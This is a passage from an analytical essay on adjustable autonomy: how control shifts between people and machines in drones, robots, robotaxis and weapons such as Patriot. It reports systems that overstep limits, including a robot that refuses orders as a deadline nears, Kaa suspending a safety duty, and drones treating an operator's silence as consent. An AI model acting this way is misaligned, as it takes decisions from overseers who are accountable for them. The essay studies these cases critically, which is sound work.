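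Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits simple settings where the car can give long notice or stop safely by itself, and that shared control suits moderately complex ones where its limits are hard to define. This seems reasonable, although Petermeijer calls the comparison hypothetical. Shared control also leaves open who decides when the guidance starts and stops, and whether the driver or the software may change its strength.

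### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tested advance notice more than any other remedy, mainly through takeover requests. It gives people time to prepare, but the machine must either predict the change or delay it until the notice period ends, and it can do neither in an emergency. Automatic emergency braking may start less than a second before a collision, and the F-16's automatic pull-up also starts at almost the last moment. Such systems need to give less notice because people don't plan around them. Drivers, for example, don't keep accelerating in the expectation that the emergency brakes will stop the car.

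Showing the current mode on a display doesn't delay the machine, but reading it takes some of the operator's attention. The eye-tracking studies show that pilots often don't look at the mode display. Dekker adds that a word such as "RETARD" helps only people who read it and already know what it implies, and recommends displays that move with the behaviour they represent.

Displaying the reason for a change could expose a wrong trigger. If the Turkish crew's display had read "landing mode, height −8 feet", they might have spotted the contradiction. Inagaki gives a similar example for cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front. When a third car cuts in, the driver may assume that the system has detected it and leave the braking to the system, which is still following the original car. Showing which car the system is following would reveal the mistake, but would not help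 if the third car cut in too close for the system to respond.

The operator and the machine can also tell each other their plans. Research from 1986 that Inagaki cites found that this dialogue gave the operator a more precise understanding of the situation but could increase workload. If the machine predicts the operator's plans instead, the operator doesn't have to communicate them, but a wrong prediction may cause a new surprise.

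A minimum time between switches prevents rapid cycling. The experiment with 15-, 30- and 60-second cycles supports the idea but doesn't establish the best interval, which probably depends on the task. With a 30-second minimum, if a problem arises five seconds after a switch, the system can't switch again for another 25 seconds, so designers would need an exception for emergencies. A very short minimum may achieve little, like the Birmingham switcher's brief pause.

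Separate thresholds for taking a task and returning it deal with the workload loop more directly. Thermostats use the same method to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. Suppose the software takes over above a workload of *U* and hands the task back below *D*, and the task itself adds *d* to the operator's workload. Just after the task returns, the workload is below *D* + *d*. To avoid triggering another takeover immediately, the designer needs:

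*U* − *D* ≥ *d*

In the earlier example, *U* is 70 and *d* is 15, so the software should hand back the choice of sectors only when the reading falls below 55. Readings fluctuate, so a designer might lower *D* to 45 for safety, but the operator would then wait longer to get the choice back. An operator with a reading of 50 could manage the sectors again, at a total of 65, but wouldn't get them back. The experiments on cycling don't test this remedy, because their switches followed a timetable rather than changes in workload.

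A small set of fixed rules is easier to learn, and a machine can apply it without inferring what the operator is thinking, but some changes will come too early, too late or when nobody needs them. The evidence for simplicity comes largely from accidents. In its report on the Asiana crash, the NTSB called for a less complex design as well as better training, and de Winter and colleagues note that mode errors are more likely when a system has many modes and can change them automatically.

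Fixed rules help only if people know them and can see the information that triggers them. The autothrottle on the Turkish flight followed a fixed rule, but the crew didn't know which altimeter it used. The drone's thirty-second rule would be easier to work with if the operator's screen counted the seconds since the last contact, which wouldn't slow the drone.

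## Allocations a person would not endorse, and who has the final say

An operator can expect a change, notice it and know what will follow, and still think it was wrong. Suppose four drones are searching for a missing walker when, at dusk, a second walker goes missing in the next valley. The software calculates that the drones are now more likely to find someone there, announces the change, gets no reply and moves all four. The calculation may be correct, but the operator had meant to decide personally when to call off the first search, because that means telling a family that nobody is looking any more. The operator would reject an arrangement that let the software make that decision, even though the team did better by the software's measure.

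### Approval on reflection

Endorsement depends on knowing the facts and having time to consider them, so a person's immediate reaction is weak evidence of whether they would endorse an allocation. An F-16's automatic pull-up may startle a pilot who will almost certainly approve of it a minute later. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a coding agent run a dangerous command, and would presumably have refused if they had read it carefully. Surprise is also a fault. More notice or a better display can fix it, but neither would satisfy the operator at dusk.

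Knowing the facts can't include knowing the outcome, or every lucky guess would count as endorsed. If the drones abandon the stream and happen to find the walker in a car park, the operator will be delighted, but may not want them to choose that way again. This makes endorsement hard to test, because an operator who reviews the search the next morning already knows how it ended. A team could show the case to another operator without revealing the outcome, but it would then be measuring that person's judgement rather than the original operator's.

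In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi give two reasons why people object to a machine's initiative. They consider well-meaning helpers who go beyond what someone asked for by doing more than the task, reaching the same result by another route, or dropping the task to serve some other interest of the person. The person may object because the initiative harms their goals, for instance by interfering with a colleague's part of the plan, or because the helper had no right to change the task, however good the change. In their account, a helper is entitled to act when both sides know that the person is committed not to oppose the action or be astonished by it.

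The operator at dusk objects that the software has no right to call off the search. Greater accuracy could remove an objection about harm, but not this one. To remove it, someone with the authority to call off a search would have to give the software that power beforehand.

### How a team ends up with an allocation nobody would approve

The software may maximise a measure that leaves something out. Friday, the scheduling agent in Electric Elves, postponed one meeting almost 50 times under a rule that ignored the other attendees. Such an omission is hard to spot in the results if the designers judge the system by the same measure, because the system seems to perform better the more it exploits the omission.

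A system may also apply a sound measure to wrong facts. Pilots would approve of an autothrottle closing the throttles 27 feet above the runway, but the crew of the Turkish Airlines flight would have rejected this at almost 2,000 feet, where a faulty altimeter triggered it.

A system may also treat silence as consent. In the valley, the operator's failure to answer at dusk does not show that the operator agreed.

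Handing a task back to a person can also produce an allocation they would not endorse, even though it appears to defer to them. Most people would approve of human control in general, but a driver who has been typing for ten minutes would not want to be given control two seconds before a bend.

### Kaa, a broken beeper and a possible mine

Kaa, which Bradshaw and colleagues described in about 2005, automatically determines whether to change what robots may or must do. They demonstrated it on naval mine clearance. Kaa extends KAoS, a set of services for writing and enforcing rules about software agents and robots. In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) explain that each KAoS policy permits an action, forbids it, requires it or waives a requirement, and can be limited to certain conditions.

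Kaa changes a robot's permissions or duties if doing so has a higher expected utility than leaving them alone. It compares the two using an influence diagram, a chart that connects a decision to the uncertain facts that affect its value.

In one example, a robot has a duty to sound a warning beep before it moves. The beeper fails, so the robot can't move. Kaa suspends the duty, and the robot moves without the beep.

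Whether a supervisor would endorse this depends on who is nearby. If moving gains the mission 10 units and injuring someone loses it 5,000 (invented figures), suspending the duty is worthwhile when the chance of an injury is below 1 in 500. A supervisor would approve of the silent robot on an empty beach, where the chance might be one in a million, but object to it in a busy hangar, where it might be one in 100. If the designers had counted delays but forgotten injuries, Kaa would suspend the duty in both places and record a gain each time.

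A supervisor might also prefer that the robot move forward slowly with its lights flashing, or that a colleague walk ahead of it. A calculation that compares only keeping the duty with suspending it will miss these options. KAoS lets whoever writes a policy attach the reason for it, which would help a supervisor judge the suspension. But Kaa can include that reason in its calculation only if someone has also given it a value.

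In the other example, a robot finds an object that may be a mine and asks the operator whether it is one. When the operator doesn't answer, the question passes to Kaa.

The operator may be at lunch, busy with another robot, or still studying the picture. Their silence gives Kaa the decision but no guidance on how to make it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the object is a mine, and consider three choices, again with invented losses:

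| Choice | Loss if it is a mine | Loss if it is harmless | Expected loss at 10% | Expected loss at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as harmless | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Treat it as a mine | 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Mark the place and return later | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If there is a 10% chance that the object is dangerous, the best choice is to mark its location, and an operator would readily endorse that because they can still decide whether it is dangerous. If the chance is 0.1%, the best choice is to treat the object as harmless. An operator who has to certify that the water is safe might reject this even if they agreed with every number, because they believe that only a person should declare an area clear.

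There is also less urgency than in the F-16, where the shortage of time justified the automatic pull-up. A mine on the seabed is usually no more dangerous in ten minutes than it is now, unless a ship is coming. Kaa should therefore intervene later, and its choices should be easier to undo.

### Limits on the system that makes the changes

KAoS treats changing a policy as an action, so policies can also govern who changes policies. An administrator could forbid Kaa from suspending safety duties or declaring an object harmless. This would stop the silent robot in the hangar, but it would also stop the one on the beach until a person released it. The restriction is worthwhile if someone can usually be reached.

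Policies can also combine badly. In Jung and colleagues' example, one policy stops a group's members from communicating with each other, and another stops them from communicating with outsiders. The policies don't contradict each other, so a conflict check finds nothing, but together they stop the members from communicating with anyone. A robot in that group couldn't ask its operator about a mine. In 2004, KAoS could not yet warn administrators about such combinations.

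Another safeguard is to enforce the rules outside the agent. KAoS does this without the agent's cooperation or any change to the agent's code, which gives some protection against faulty or malicious agents. If a separate component on each drone rejects every waypoint beyond the ridge, a planning error can't take the drone there.

Outside enforcement does little against mistaken sensing. A robot that mistakes a mine for a rock will request permission to pass a rock, and may well get it. The enforcer also needs up-to-date information. KAoS can speed up enforcement by giving a system a stored list of the things a policy covers, which the system refreshes by contacting a central directory. Suppose a policy forbids the drones to fly near any rescue helicopter on the list. If a second helicopter arrives while a drone is behind the ridge and can't reach the directory, the drone's list won't include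 it.

Designers can also fix the order in which a system consults people and software. In the mine example, the operator comes before Kaa. In *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, Roehr and Shi describe another framework that passes each decision along a set sequence until it reaches a person or robot capable of making it. They criticize the framework for not specifying what makes a decision-maker capable. If capable means available, software, which is nearly always available, will qualify more often than busy people.

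A fixed order stops the software from going first, but it doesn't improve the software's decision when its turn comes. Giving three people two minutes each also delays the software by six minutes, and in an emergency all three may be listening to the same radio call.

### Free to step back, but not to step up

A simpler safeguard lets a system lower its own autonomy at any time but raise it only with a person's consent. A drone with low confidence in its camera can hand back the choice of sectors at once. If it later overestimates the camera's reliability, it can't take over that choice without consent. This rule would have kept the drones in the first valley at dusk.

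In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) built something close to it. Their system has four levels of autonomy, in which a person performs the action, approves it beforehand, supervises it and can override it, or isn't involved. The system learns from approvals, refusals and overrides which level is most efficient in each situation, taking the human's effort into account. It must get permission before it tries a level that its current rules don't allow, which the paper calls "gated exploration".

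On a simulated campus, a delivery robot initially asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th run it never asked, and it did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. Reaching that point took about 275 human responses, most of them early on.

Basich and colleagues prove that their system eventually settles on the best level of autonomy, but the proof assumes that the person's answers are consistent and follow a stable pattern. They concede that a person who misjudges the robot will hold it at the wrong level. People's answers may also become less reliable as they give more of them. The coding-agent testers became less likely to refuse the dangerous command as they answered more requests, so a system that learned from their later answers would gain autonomy because its supervisor was tired.

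Roehr and Shi rely on a track record instead. Their concept, intended for robots on the Moon, gives each robot a trust score *τ* based on past success and a self-confidence score *κ*, both between 0 and 1. The robot works by itself as long as

*κ* > 1 − *τ*

and asks for help as soon as its confidence falls below that limit. A robot with a trust score of 0.2 must be more than 80% confident, while one with a score of 0.9 need only be more than 10% confident. To move up a level, the robot must have done at least 100 tasks at its current level and succeeded in at least 80% of them.

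A person might not endorse every promotion this produces. If a fault wrecks the robot once in 100 tasks on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the first 100. Roehr and Shi acknowledge that a few critical errors can matter more than many small ones, and they plan to change their trust score to reflect this. They also found in simulation that requiring only 80% reliability led the robot away from its most reliable autonomy level. The robot met the designers' target, but an operator with one irreplaceable rover might have wanted a stricter one.

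### When stepping back is the dangerous move

Letting a machine freely reduce its own autonomy is safe only if the machine can wait. In Basich and colleagues' other test, a self-driving car has to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane, and must get a person's approval first or let the person drive. Once in that lane, the car cannot safely wait, because stopping to ask would leave it facing traffic, and another vehicle may have taken the space behind it. The researchers therefore removed the option to ask at that point, so permission to enter the lane has to cover the rest of the manoeuvre. The car continues under supervision, and the person can override it.

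Driverless cars waiting for human permission added to congestion in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes asked a human to confirm that it was safe to go, and a sudden spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed the replies. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

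Each request was cautious on its own. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. No responsible person would endorse that wait for a junction the car could have crossed by itself. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now refining them for its larger operations.

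The human given the decision may also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

This doesn't prove that the car would have done better alone. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Since neither the car nor the human was reliable, it would have been safer to drive on only if both found the way clear. Waiting behind a bus delays the car by perhaps a minute. The same rule would be a bad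 one for a car in the oncoming lane, where waiting is itself dangerous.

The one-way rule therefore needs a condition. A system should be free to lower its autonomy if it can first reach a state in which waiting does little harm, or if the person receiving the task has confirmed that they are ready. Otherwise it should keep the task and warn that person.

### People who didn't mind a disobedient robot

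These safeguards are based on the assumption that people care about a machine exceeding its authority. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), found that people may not mind when doing so helps the team. Ten students played the leader of a team exploring a planet. In each four-minute run, they looked for boxes that stood for rock formations and solved a multiplication problem inside each one. They also directed a simulated robot by voice. The mission failed unless the robot found a spot with a good signal and spent 15 seconds there transmitting the results.

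Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with a robot that could act by itself. The independent robot gave each of its goals a priority, calculated from importance and urgency. Obeying the student had a constant priority, while the priorities of finding a good spot to transmit from and of transmitting rose as time ran out. After 150 seconds, finding a spot took precedence over obedience, so the robot started searching by itself if it wasn't already at one. After 195 seconds, it started the transmission if the student hadn't. During the last 90 seconds of a run, it could therefore refuse orders that got in the way, and it gave its reasons. If told to stop, for example, it might apologise and explain that it was looking for a place to transmit.

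| Average result | Robot that only obeyed | Robot that could act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Orders given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| "Acted like a member of the team", from 1 to 9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands", from 1 to 9 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The difference in transmissions was far too large to be due to chance, though the difference in correct answers may have been. Nine of the ten students gave orders that the independent robot refused, but they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot and found it more helpful. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people can set aside a wish for unconditional obedience when the team benefits.

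This is good evidence that people don't always resent a machine that overrules them, but weaker evidence that they would endorse one. The students gave their ratings afterwards, when they knew that the independent robot had usually saved the mission. Nobody had told them how the two robots differed, so they weren't judging the rule that put the deadline above their orders. Everyone also agreed on the goal, and the robot was right about it, so an objection about harm could hardly arise. The students had met the robot less than an hour before, so they had little reason to feel that it had usurped their role.

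Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a much more informative test, in which the robot's independent actions would harm the team. They also expected that people might be less tolerant of disobedience from a physical robot in the same room. A search coordinator with twenty years' experience, who will have to face the walker's family, might tolerate it even less.

### An order to crash

A team that hasn't decided who has the final say in a disagreement risks the conflict for control that Chiou and colleagues saw with their real robot. Existing systems assign the final say in very different ways.

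| System | Who can increase the machine's autonomy | Who prevails | What enforces this |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAoS with Kaa | An administrator, or Kaa | The policy with precedence; the administrator if precedence is unclear | Services outside the agent |
| Basich and colleagues' system | The system, once a person agrees | The human, always | The system's own planner, which considers only permitted levels |
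| Schermerhorn and Scheutz's robot | The robot, as the deadline approaches | The robot, once the deadline outranks obedience | The robot's own goal priorities |
| The F-16's collision avoidance | The system, at almost the last moment | The pilot, who must press a switch or push hard on the stick | The flight control software |

A policy might forbid a drone to obey any order that would make it crash. If the operator tells the drone to descend to 400 metres where the ground is at 450, they have almost certainly mistyped the number or misread the map. The drone's refusal is what the operator would want once they saw the mistake. The policy also protects the drone from an intruder who has taken over the radio link.

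Now suppose the drone has a damaged rotor and is drifting towards the helicopter lifting the walker out. The operator orders the drone to fly into the hillside. Whoever wrote the policy didn't foresee this, and the drone's software may not distinguish this order from the typing error. If the drone rejects the order, the operator is responsible for the people in the helicopter but can't protect them, which is the double bind that Feigh and colleagues warn about.

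The ban can be the worse policy even if mistakes are far more common than emergencies like this one. Suppose 99 of every 100 orders to crash are mistakes. Obeying every order destroys 99 drones for nothing, so the ban is better only if those drones are worth more than whatever the one deliberate crash would save, and they are worth less than a helicopter full of people.

A confirmation step avoids most of this choice. The drone could warn the operator that the order will destroy it, and obey if the operator repeats the order using a separate control. This would take a few seconds, catch most typing errors and leave the final say with the operator. The F-16 uses a similar method, since its pilots can cancel a recovery but are unlikely to do so by accident. The method depends on such warnings being rare, because an operator who confirms 50 routine orders an hour will probably confirm this one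 without reading it. It also fails against an intruder, who can confirm an order as easily as the operator can.

A person wrote the policy that bans crashing, so when a drone refuses the operator's order because of it, the disagreement is between the operator and that person. The policy writer had time to think, but the operator can see the helicopter. KAoS resolves such conflicts by comparing the policies' priority numbers and most recent update times. In 2004 Jung and colleagues planned to also let administrators use the relative authority of the people who wrote the policies. None of these criteria accounts for which person knows more about the current situation.

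There is a strong case for letting a person overrule the software whenever that person is awake and informed and has time to act. The main exceptions are emergencies like the one over Arizona, where the pilot was unconscious and could not use their final authority. It is less clear that the person on the spot should always be able to override a rule that another person made in advance, because an operator may be panicking or may want to do something that their superiors have forbidden for good reason. For the drone, a sensible compromise is to let the operator lift the ban on crashing after a deliberate confirmation, and to require a second person's agreement for orders that could endanger people on the ground.

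## Who may change the level of autonomy in military systems

Unlike civilian search teams, armed forces face an opponent, who can jam the radio link so that the operator can't change the machine's autonomy, or attack so quickly that nobody has time to. Both are reasons to let the machine start changes itself. But armed forces need a named commander to answer for each use of force, which is a reason to leave such changes to people. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in reaching them.

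### What the US directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when deciding to use force. The directive still permits autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. With such a weapon, a commander might exercise judgment mainly by deciding when and where to activate it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, but an operator must select the ones it engages.

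The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, and must show the system's status and which actions are the operator's job. Operators can therefore start a change in autonomy, but the directive doesn't expressly reserve that power for them.

If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. For example, if a drone has ten minutes to attack a missile launcher inside a marked area and the launcher leaves that area, the drone must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. This resembles the rule that a machine may reduce its own autonomy but needs consent to increase it.

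Senior officials control which levels of autonomy a weapon can have. Three of them must approve most autonomous weapons, including those that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review. The directive also refers to a "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. Changing this matrix may mean testing the whole weapon again.

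Weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment when an attack is very fast or very large. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can technically act fully autonomously, and only policy limits them to semi-autonomous use.

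### A rewrite under way

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would offset those risks if the update reduced testing or people's ability to exercise judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego also lists a question about how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on US troops. The rewrite was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December.

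Congress may set its own rules. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop its actions, and that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic used to choose targets, which could help investigators establish whether a person or the machine started a change in autonomy. According to Liang, the House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

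Under a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but hasn't released, AI would reportedly initiate strikes and commanders would monitor them, with perhaps only seconds to veto them. This account comes from a company blog post, SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Other second-hand accounts describe the change as a future possibility, and Hegseth has told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". If the blog post is right, a commander who was busy with something else would allow a strike by failing to respond.

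Allied rules are no more precise about who may initiate a change in autonomy. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes NATO's principles for military AI, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain's wording is "appropriate human oversight". A commander could meet either standard by approving each engagement or by supervising a machine that starts engagements itself.

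### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can engage automatically unless its crew intervenes, or it can leave the decision to fire to the crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot.

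In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading for the battery. The battery's equipment sent the aircraft an identification signal and received no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

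The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were based on types found around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. The battery's own data link equipment was still in transit, so the crew had to communicate with headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring unit. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

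A Patriot battery shot down the Hornet without an order to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes how Patriot's software showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready without realising that it was in automatic mode. The battery fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot might face. In effect, the people who designed the system and its training had chosen how much crews would rely on automation long before the crews reached Iraq.

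The war involved far fewer missiles than a heavy attack would. The Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false alarms for nine real missiles, so 69% of alarms would be correct. At one mistake in 1,000 flights, there would be 41 false alarms, and only 18% of alarms would be correct. These error rates are invented, but they show how a system that is acceptable in a mass attack can be dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

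The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification of friendly aircraft and better information sharing between units. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, argued in 2017 that training still didn't prepare crews well enough to supervise the automation.

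Letting a person start the engagement would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because a person did decide to fire. The crew had little information beyond the software's mistaken classification and had been trained to trust the software. If operators approve nine out of ten false alarms, requiring their approval prevents only one in ten mistaken engagements. Someone at headquarters who knew more about friendly flights might have told the crew to hold fire, but the battery's poor communications made that less likely.

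Human initiation might have helped more in the Hornet case. The officer's order set off events that the officer didn't expect, much as the Turkish Airlines crew's choice of descent let the autothrottle switch to its landing mode. Requiring a separate order to fire would have given the officer's crew a chance to question the track, though they might still have believed it. Commanders could also have reserved automatic mode for periods when they expected a mass attack, but they would then have had to recognise such an attack early enough to switch it on.

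### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

A *loyal wingman* is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes on part of the fighter's mission. The pilot has to supervise it while flying and fighting, so every exchange with it takes attention from those tasks.

*Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2024) considers how an F-35 pilot and such drones could attack an enemy's air defences together. The mission has five main tasks: collecting sensor data, updating the target data, jamming, striking, and assessing the damage. The paper compares three ways of organising the work.

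- With *levels of automation*, planners decide in advance how much of each task the drone does. The drone might collect sensor data largely by itself, while the pilot remains in charge of target data and strikes because of the rules of engagement.
- With *mixed initiative*, the drone might report a new radar unprompted, ask the pilot to clarify a target, or request permission to attack. Only in assessing the damage do the two negotiate with no fixed division of responsibility.
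- With *coactive design*, the pilot and the drone are built to depend on each other. Each must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

Coactive design concerns what a team needs to coordinate any change in autonomy, whoever starts it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not see how doubtful the aircraft's classification was or predict that the classification would soon change.

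Stensrud and colleagues rated the three approaches using experience from workshops with military officers. "Complexity" here means the number of enemy radars, launchers and command posts, and "rapid change" mainly means the arrival of enemy fighters.

| Conditions | Levels of automation | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Low coordination, medium cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, high cost |
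| High complexity | High coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |
| Rapid change | Medium coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |

The paper concludes that levels of automation are preferable in simple, stable conditions and the other two approaches in complex or changing ones. The ratings don't fully support this. Levels of automation scored lowest for coordination in the simple case, where they should have done best, and scored high in the complex one. Mixed initiative scored high throughout but was always demanding, partly because the pilot could have too many exchanges to deal with.

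The ratings are preliminary, and nobody flew a mission to test them. Stensrud and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare the three approaches in four combinations of complexity and change, with both drones that follow a preset plan and drones that react to events.

They also argue that fixed levels can still demand the pilot's attention, because the pilot depends on the drone to finish whole tasks and may have to keep checking its progress. Under mixed initiative, the pilot can treat the drone's contribution as optional and ignore it when busy.

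The US Air Force's version of the loyal wingman is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Most public information about it concerns how people fly it. Anduril and General Atomics build the first two prototypes. Anduril said its aircraft made its first flight in October 2025 without an operator steering it by stick and throttle. The same month, in a General Atomics test, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an older drone, the MQ-20.

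These tests show that a person can give such an aircraft a task and leave the flying to software. They don't show whether the aircraft may take on more decisions during a mission without a person's permission, and the Air Force has published little about that. Under the 2023 directive, an armed version could attack only targets selected by an operator unless it had approval as an autonomous weapon or qualified for an exemption.

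### Two people and five robots on a pier

Some military teams let people and software start different kinds of change. *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues) describes an exercise in which two people and five robots searched a cluttered Navy pier for an intruder. The people gave orders in ordinary language and could steer the robots directly, let them search by themselves, or choose a level of autonomy in between.

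The commander split the team in two during the exercise, appointed a leader for each new team, and later rearranged the teams. Leaders could change what their members did and which rules applied to them. KAoS, the policy software that Kaa extends, enforced the chain of command and made robots acknowledge requests and report problems.

The network software could also start a change. If a robot moved out of range, the software would detect the lost connection and order another robot or device to move to where it could relay the signal. It could choose only from those that people had already authorised to act as relays. This division of control is sensible because a person may not notice a broken connection and cannot reach the robot on the other side of it.

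Borrowing a robot as a relay could still disrupt a search. For example, a leader might have sent the robot to watch an exit, and the intruder could leave while the robot was restoring the network. Policies could protect robots with essential jobs, but someone would have to keep the list of protected robots up to date.

Johnson and colleagues also describe Kab, a component that suggests ways around equipment failures. If a robot must watch for movement and its camera fails, Kab might suggest using sonar or giving the job to another robot. Kaa can then compare these options with suspending the duty. The paper contains no measurements of the team's performance, so the exercise shows that such a team can work but not that it works better than one in which people start every change.

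### Different levels for different stages of a decision

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a more recent naval study, examines whether one level of autonomy suits a whole decision. The researchers built two sets of controls for an operator supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats on surveillance. With the first, the boats' software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. With the second, the operator set goals, the software chose and carried out the tasks, and the operator could intervene afterwards.

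Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that progressed from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither design was clearly better throughout. The researchers then combined them and showed the result to two more experts, who preferred different levels at different stages:

| Stage | What the software does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Collects and filters information about nearby vessels | Look at the detailed data |
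| Orient | Suggests what is happening and explains why | Check the suggestion against unfiltered data |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions | Overrule the ranking or create another action |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres, such as avoiding another boat | Approve dangerous or escalatory actions |

This arrangement reduces the need to change the level of autonomy during an emergency, because the dangerous step already has a stricter level than the others. But the operator's approval still depends on the software. If the software filters out a fishing boat's signal at the first stage, the operator may approve an action at the last stage without knowing the boat is there. The unfiltered view helps only if the operator has time to look at it, which the Patriot crew would hardly have had.

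The design's handling of approval is a more serious problem. Its "human-approved" mode carries out an action if the operator approves it or if a visible countdown expires. An operator busy with another boat could therefore "approve" an escalation by doing nothing. This might be acceptable for a routine manoeuvre, but the design uses the mode for safety-critical actions. It would be better for such an action to lapse when the countdown ends, unless a commander has decided beforehand that failing to act would be worse.

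Operators can set the modes before a mission and can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission. The lock prevents a hasty switch under pressure, but it also prevents a switch in response to a situation nobody foresaw. Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion and the risk of relying too much on the software in the early stages among the design's disadvantages. Because the study used only four experts, it is better evidence that a single level of autonomy can be a poor fit than that this particular mixture is right.

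### When the link is lost

Once an uncrewed system has lost its link, its operator can't start, approve or veto a change in its autonomy, so what happens next depends on rules written earlier. Stensrud and colleagues note that a wingman may also have to keep radio silence to avoid detection, which requires more programming before the mission.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required that, if communications failed or became unreliable, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule of this kind, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has a similar effect. It also requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement as intended to end it or get more operator input. Without a communications link, the weapon can't get that input, so it must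 end the engagement.

An opponent complicates the choice of rule. If losing the link gives a drone more freedom to attack, an enemy with a jammer can decide when it gets that freedom, perhaps when it is over a crowded town. If losing the link always sends the drone home, the enemy can end its mission by jamming it. The best rule therefore treats the drone's decisions separately, according to how much harm each could do:

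| Decision | A reasonable rule when the link is lost |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions and bad weather | The drone decides alone |
| Regaining contact | The drone moves within an approved area or to an agreed meeting point |
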